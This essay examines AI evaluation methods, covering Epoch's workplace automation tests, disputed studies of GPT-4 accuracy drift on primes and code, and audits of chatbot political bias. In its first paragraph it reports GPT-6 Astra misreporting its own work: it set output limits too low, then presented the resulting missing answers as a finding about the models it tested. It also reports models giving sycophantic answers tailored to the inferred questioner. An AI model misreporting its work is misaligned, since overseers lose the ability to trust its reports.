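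The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low for the models it was testing that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

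Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch now partly automates it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the next versions and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee. The two models in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a high place on such an index evidently does not mean that a model can do a particular job unsupervised.

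Kapoor and Narayanan have since worked on evaluation themselves. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs agents through a common set of benchmarks and reports how much the runs cost and how often they succeed. This is useful to someone choosing an agent, but it doesn't study professionals at work, which is what they asked for in 2023.

### The forecast about replacing professionals

In their March essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the idea of ChatGPT replacing professionals "remains far-fetched". They noted that automation had eliminated only one of 270 jobs in the 1950 census, elevator operator.

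This was right about ChatGPT in 2023. Two and a half years later, much better models could still complete almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But it looks much weaker as a guide to the years ahead, because the best result on the index then rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about 13 months. The census figure was never strong support either, because it counts only occupations that disappeared altogether and would miss one that lost most of its workers. Mazeika and colleagues give another reason to distrust the precedent. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next, while an AI with general skills might be able to.

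The objection to exams holds whether or not this forecast is right. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in March 2023, years before agents could complete even a few percent of ordinary freelance projects. If a model does replace lawyers one day, the evidence for that will have to come from its performance on legal work rather than on exams.

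## Two studies of ChatGPT that the authors ran again

The talk's other two cases were academic studies that had made headlines. Narayanan and Kapoor asked OpenAI's models the researchers' questions again under somewhat different conditions and got very different results.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news outlets then asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and others said that it was.

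All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have got full marks. In their July essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out any with a factor below 30, so that the models could not recognize a number as composite from its last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

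Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, adding 500 composites drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On the resulting 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The researchers also read eight of the March version's answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

One of the answers they printed, on whether 19,997 is prime, was already in dispute. GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to try, up to 139, then stated that none of them divides 19,997. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor say the model only pretended to check. They would have accepted a list of remainders as clear evidence of checking, and they admit there is a gray area between that and a bare statement.

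The following calculation appears in neither work. Suppose a model looks only at the last digit, calling every multiple of 2 or 5 composite and everything else prime, except that it wrongly calls 12 of the 500 primes composite. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 11,401 (67.4 percent) are multiples of 2 or 5. The model would therefore get about 337 of 500 random composites right, but none of the composites Narayanan and Kapoor used. The table compares it with a model that calls nearly everything composite.

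| Model | Primes only | With Narayanan and Kapoor's composites | With random composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the last digit | 97.6% | 48.8% | 82.5% |
| Nearly always answers "composite" | 2.4% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, March (published) | 97.6% | no figure | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June (published) | 2.4% | no figure | 51.1% |

A model that does no real division can thus score within two points of the March version. The examples in the revised paper fit this explanation. The March version recognized 16,450 and 9,175 as composite but made a division error when testing whether 3 goes into 4,323. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore nearly right about prime numbers. They went too far in calling all four versions "equally awful", because the composites they tested excluded the easy cases that the March version could handle.

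Chen and colleagues added a second mathematical test in the revision, in which GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in March to 35.2 percent in June. The June version answered "one" most of the time, so a fixed guess seems to be right about a third of the time. Guessing alone therefore does not explain the March score, and that version must have done much of the arithmetic.

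The June version had stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them. Its average answer on this test shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for steps, the March version scored 27.0 percent and the June version 32.0, so the March version's advantage on happy numbers came entirely from writing out its steps. Narayanan and Kapoor had also noticed the missing steps, but they thought these hardly mattered, because on prime numbers the model had listed steps without carrying them out.

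This still fits the distinction between capability and behavior. The June version might have done the sums if a user had found a prompt that made it write them out. In the slides, Narayanan and Kapoor say that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability, but they don't give one that worked.

Their criticism of the programming test held up better. Chen and colleagues had sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems to an automatic judge, and the share that passed fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and these kept the judge from running it. With the marks removed, 35 of the June programs passed (70 percent), while the March result stayed at 26 (52 percent). The improvement could be luck, but there is no sign of a decline.

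Chen and colleagues replied that ignoring an instruction to produce "the code only" is itself a fault, and that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. In one very strict test, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and compliance fell from 99.5 to 0.5 percent because the June version capitalized the first letter. But in a test of a program that used GPT-4 to look up answers in Wikipedia, the March version often broke the required format, and accuracy rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent with the June version. Any of these changes could break software built on the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor agreed was a serious problem for developers.

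### Capability and reliability in newer models

Narayanan and Kapoor expected GPT-4's capabilities to stay largely the same because they believed capabilities come from pre-training. That expectation was reasonable for two versions released three months apart in 2023, although OpenAI did not say what it had changed.

The assumption that training after pre-training changes only a model's behavior, not its capabilities, is much weaker now that developers follow pre-training with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries before this training and nine times in ten afterwards. Whether the training created the capability or brought out something already there, in practice only the later version can solve the problem. A tester who compares two versions of a chatbot in 2026 therefore can't assume that they differ only in behavior.

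The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably has not gone away. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When models got credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the average for these five fell to 85.8 percent. Yet all five could solve every group at least some of the time.

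Prompt sensitivity explains only part of this, since a model can also give different answers to the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong, so the models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions. Even so, one correct answer is poor evidence that a model will get the next version of the question right.

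### Does ChatGPT favor Democrats?

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) tested ChatGPT with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. ChatGPT answered the questionnaire 100 times as itself, 100 times as an average Democrat and 100 times as an average Republican. Its own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those it gave as a Democrat and −0.12 with those it gave as a Republican. Motoki and colleagues found similar leanings toward Labour in Britain and Lula in Brazil, and concluded that ChatGPT had a strong and systematic bias to the left.

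In their August essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that when they simply asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements, it refused 52 times (84 percent) with GPT-4 and 33 times (53 percent) with GPT-3.5. They counted an answer as a refusal even if it went on to give the view of a third party, such as economists, so some refusals could still have influenced a reader. When they forced a multiple-choice answer, both models responded directly about 80 percent of the time.

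In the original study the model never refused. Motoki and colleagues put all the statements in one prompt and asked for a bare list of the model's own choice on each, along with the average Democrat's and the average Republican's. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that this looked like a request from a computer program, which OpenAI had probably trained its models to follow closely. They added that people do not talk to chatbots this way.

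The 80 percent figure is no more stable than the others. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different multiple-choice survey, with 1,506 questions from opinion polls, and told it to "Pick the best single option". The March version answered 97.6 percent of the questions and the June version only 22.1 percent. The questions, the wording and possibly the version of GPT-4 differed from those in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, so it is impossible to say why the results differed. But response rates evidently vary widely even when a model is told to choose from a list.

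Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that Motoki and colleagues "didn't test ChatGPT", because the team used the older text-davinci-003. The objection is weaker than it sounds, since the two concede in a footnote to their essay that Motoki's team also tested text-davinci-002, which ChatGPT ran on in its first few months.

The most damaging objection came from Colin Fraser, who tried the study's prompt in ChatGPT itself. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes his finding that ChatGPT agreed 81 percent of the time with whichever party the prompt mentioned first. Motoki and colleagues had shuffled the questions in every round, but that did not change the order of the parties. In their prompt the Democrat's choice came directly after the model's own, and the model may often have repeated what it had just written.

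Fraser's test shows that the correlation of 0.96 is nearly worthless as a measure of bias, but it does not discredit the whole study. Motoki and colleagues also placed the model's own answers on the Political Compass chart, where they fell on the left, among the Democrat's answers. That result does not depend on a comparison between parties, although the answers still came from the same artificial prompt.

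Narayanan and Kapoor used the news coverage as an example of hype. They found that neither the Washington Post story nor the Forbes story included comment from an independent researcher. They thought people were eager for papers that confirmed what they already believed about AI, and that prompt sensitivity made it easy to produce the evidence. But two articles are a small sample, and Scientific American's account of the GPT-4 study quoted Kapoor and two other computer scientists who had not worked on it.

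### Bias and the people who ask

In the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that a chatbot's political bias exists only relative to a population of users. Suppose a chatbot writes balanced answers about taxes and one-sided answers about immigration. It will be almost neutral for people who want help with a tax return but quite biased for people who argue about the border. A researcher can't say how biased it is overall without knowing who asks what, so Narayanan and Kapoor wanted data on real use.

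Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) answered some of the criticism in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. They asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to respond as an average American and compared its answers with a Pew Research Center survey, instead of relying on the model's idea of each party. GPT-4's average American was closer to left-wing Americans than the real one was, with regression coefficients of 0.75 and 0.45. But with only 19 questions, the difference is less than two standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The test also measures how well GPT-4 imitates Americans, which is not quite the same as its own political leaning.

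They also had GPT-4 write short essays from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 of 19 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, and equally close on two. Writing essays is much more like ordinary use than answering a questionnaire, and if the leaning varies by theme, the overall bias would depend on what people ask about.

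A model's answers also depend on who it is told is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no information about the questioner, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the questioner was presented as a progressive Democrat.

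The shift to the left was smaller partly because there was less room for it. Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the models respond to the usual test prompt as if it came from a left-leaning questioner. When they asked the models what answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, even with no identity given. This is suggestive, but a model's explanation of its answers can differ from what produces them. The models do lean left by default in these tests, but that default doesn't predict what a conservative user will read.

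Wording alone may matter less than it did in 2023. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight models answered a questionnaire and then a paraphrased version of it. The average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is "no reliable and consistent way" to elicit a model's opinions, at least for averages over many answers.

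A model's answers still depend heavily on how hard the tester pushes. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

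*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, tested ChatGPT in conditions much closer to ordinary use. In the last days before the same elections, 160 people asked ChatGPT a set of political questions from their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The figures are preliminary, and the researchers chose the questions, but the result supports the idea that bias depends partly on the user and suggests that the user's effect is small.

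Most models gave similar results on writing tasks. Before Sweden's election that autumn, researchers collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the texts favored no single party and usually fell near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok's, which differed mainly on migration, crime and gender.

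### What the developers have published

Developers now run their own tests. Anthropic gives a model pairs of prompts from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the two answers. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores for two newer models of its own, 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6.

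These scores depend partly on which model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs down, apparently because it gave more weight to equal quality than a GPT grader did. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

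OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticizes multiple-choice tests much as Narayanan and Kapoor had two years earlier. The company wrote roughly 500 open-ended questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage and opinions stated as the model's own. OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones.

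OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of responses showed any sign of political bias. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for this kind of evidence, but it is a single number from OpenAI's own grader. It also covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of political responses could be biased. OpenAI did not publish the actual share of responses that were political.
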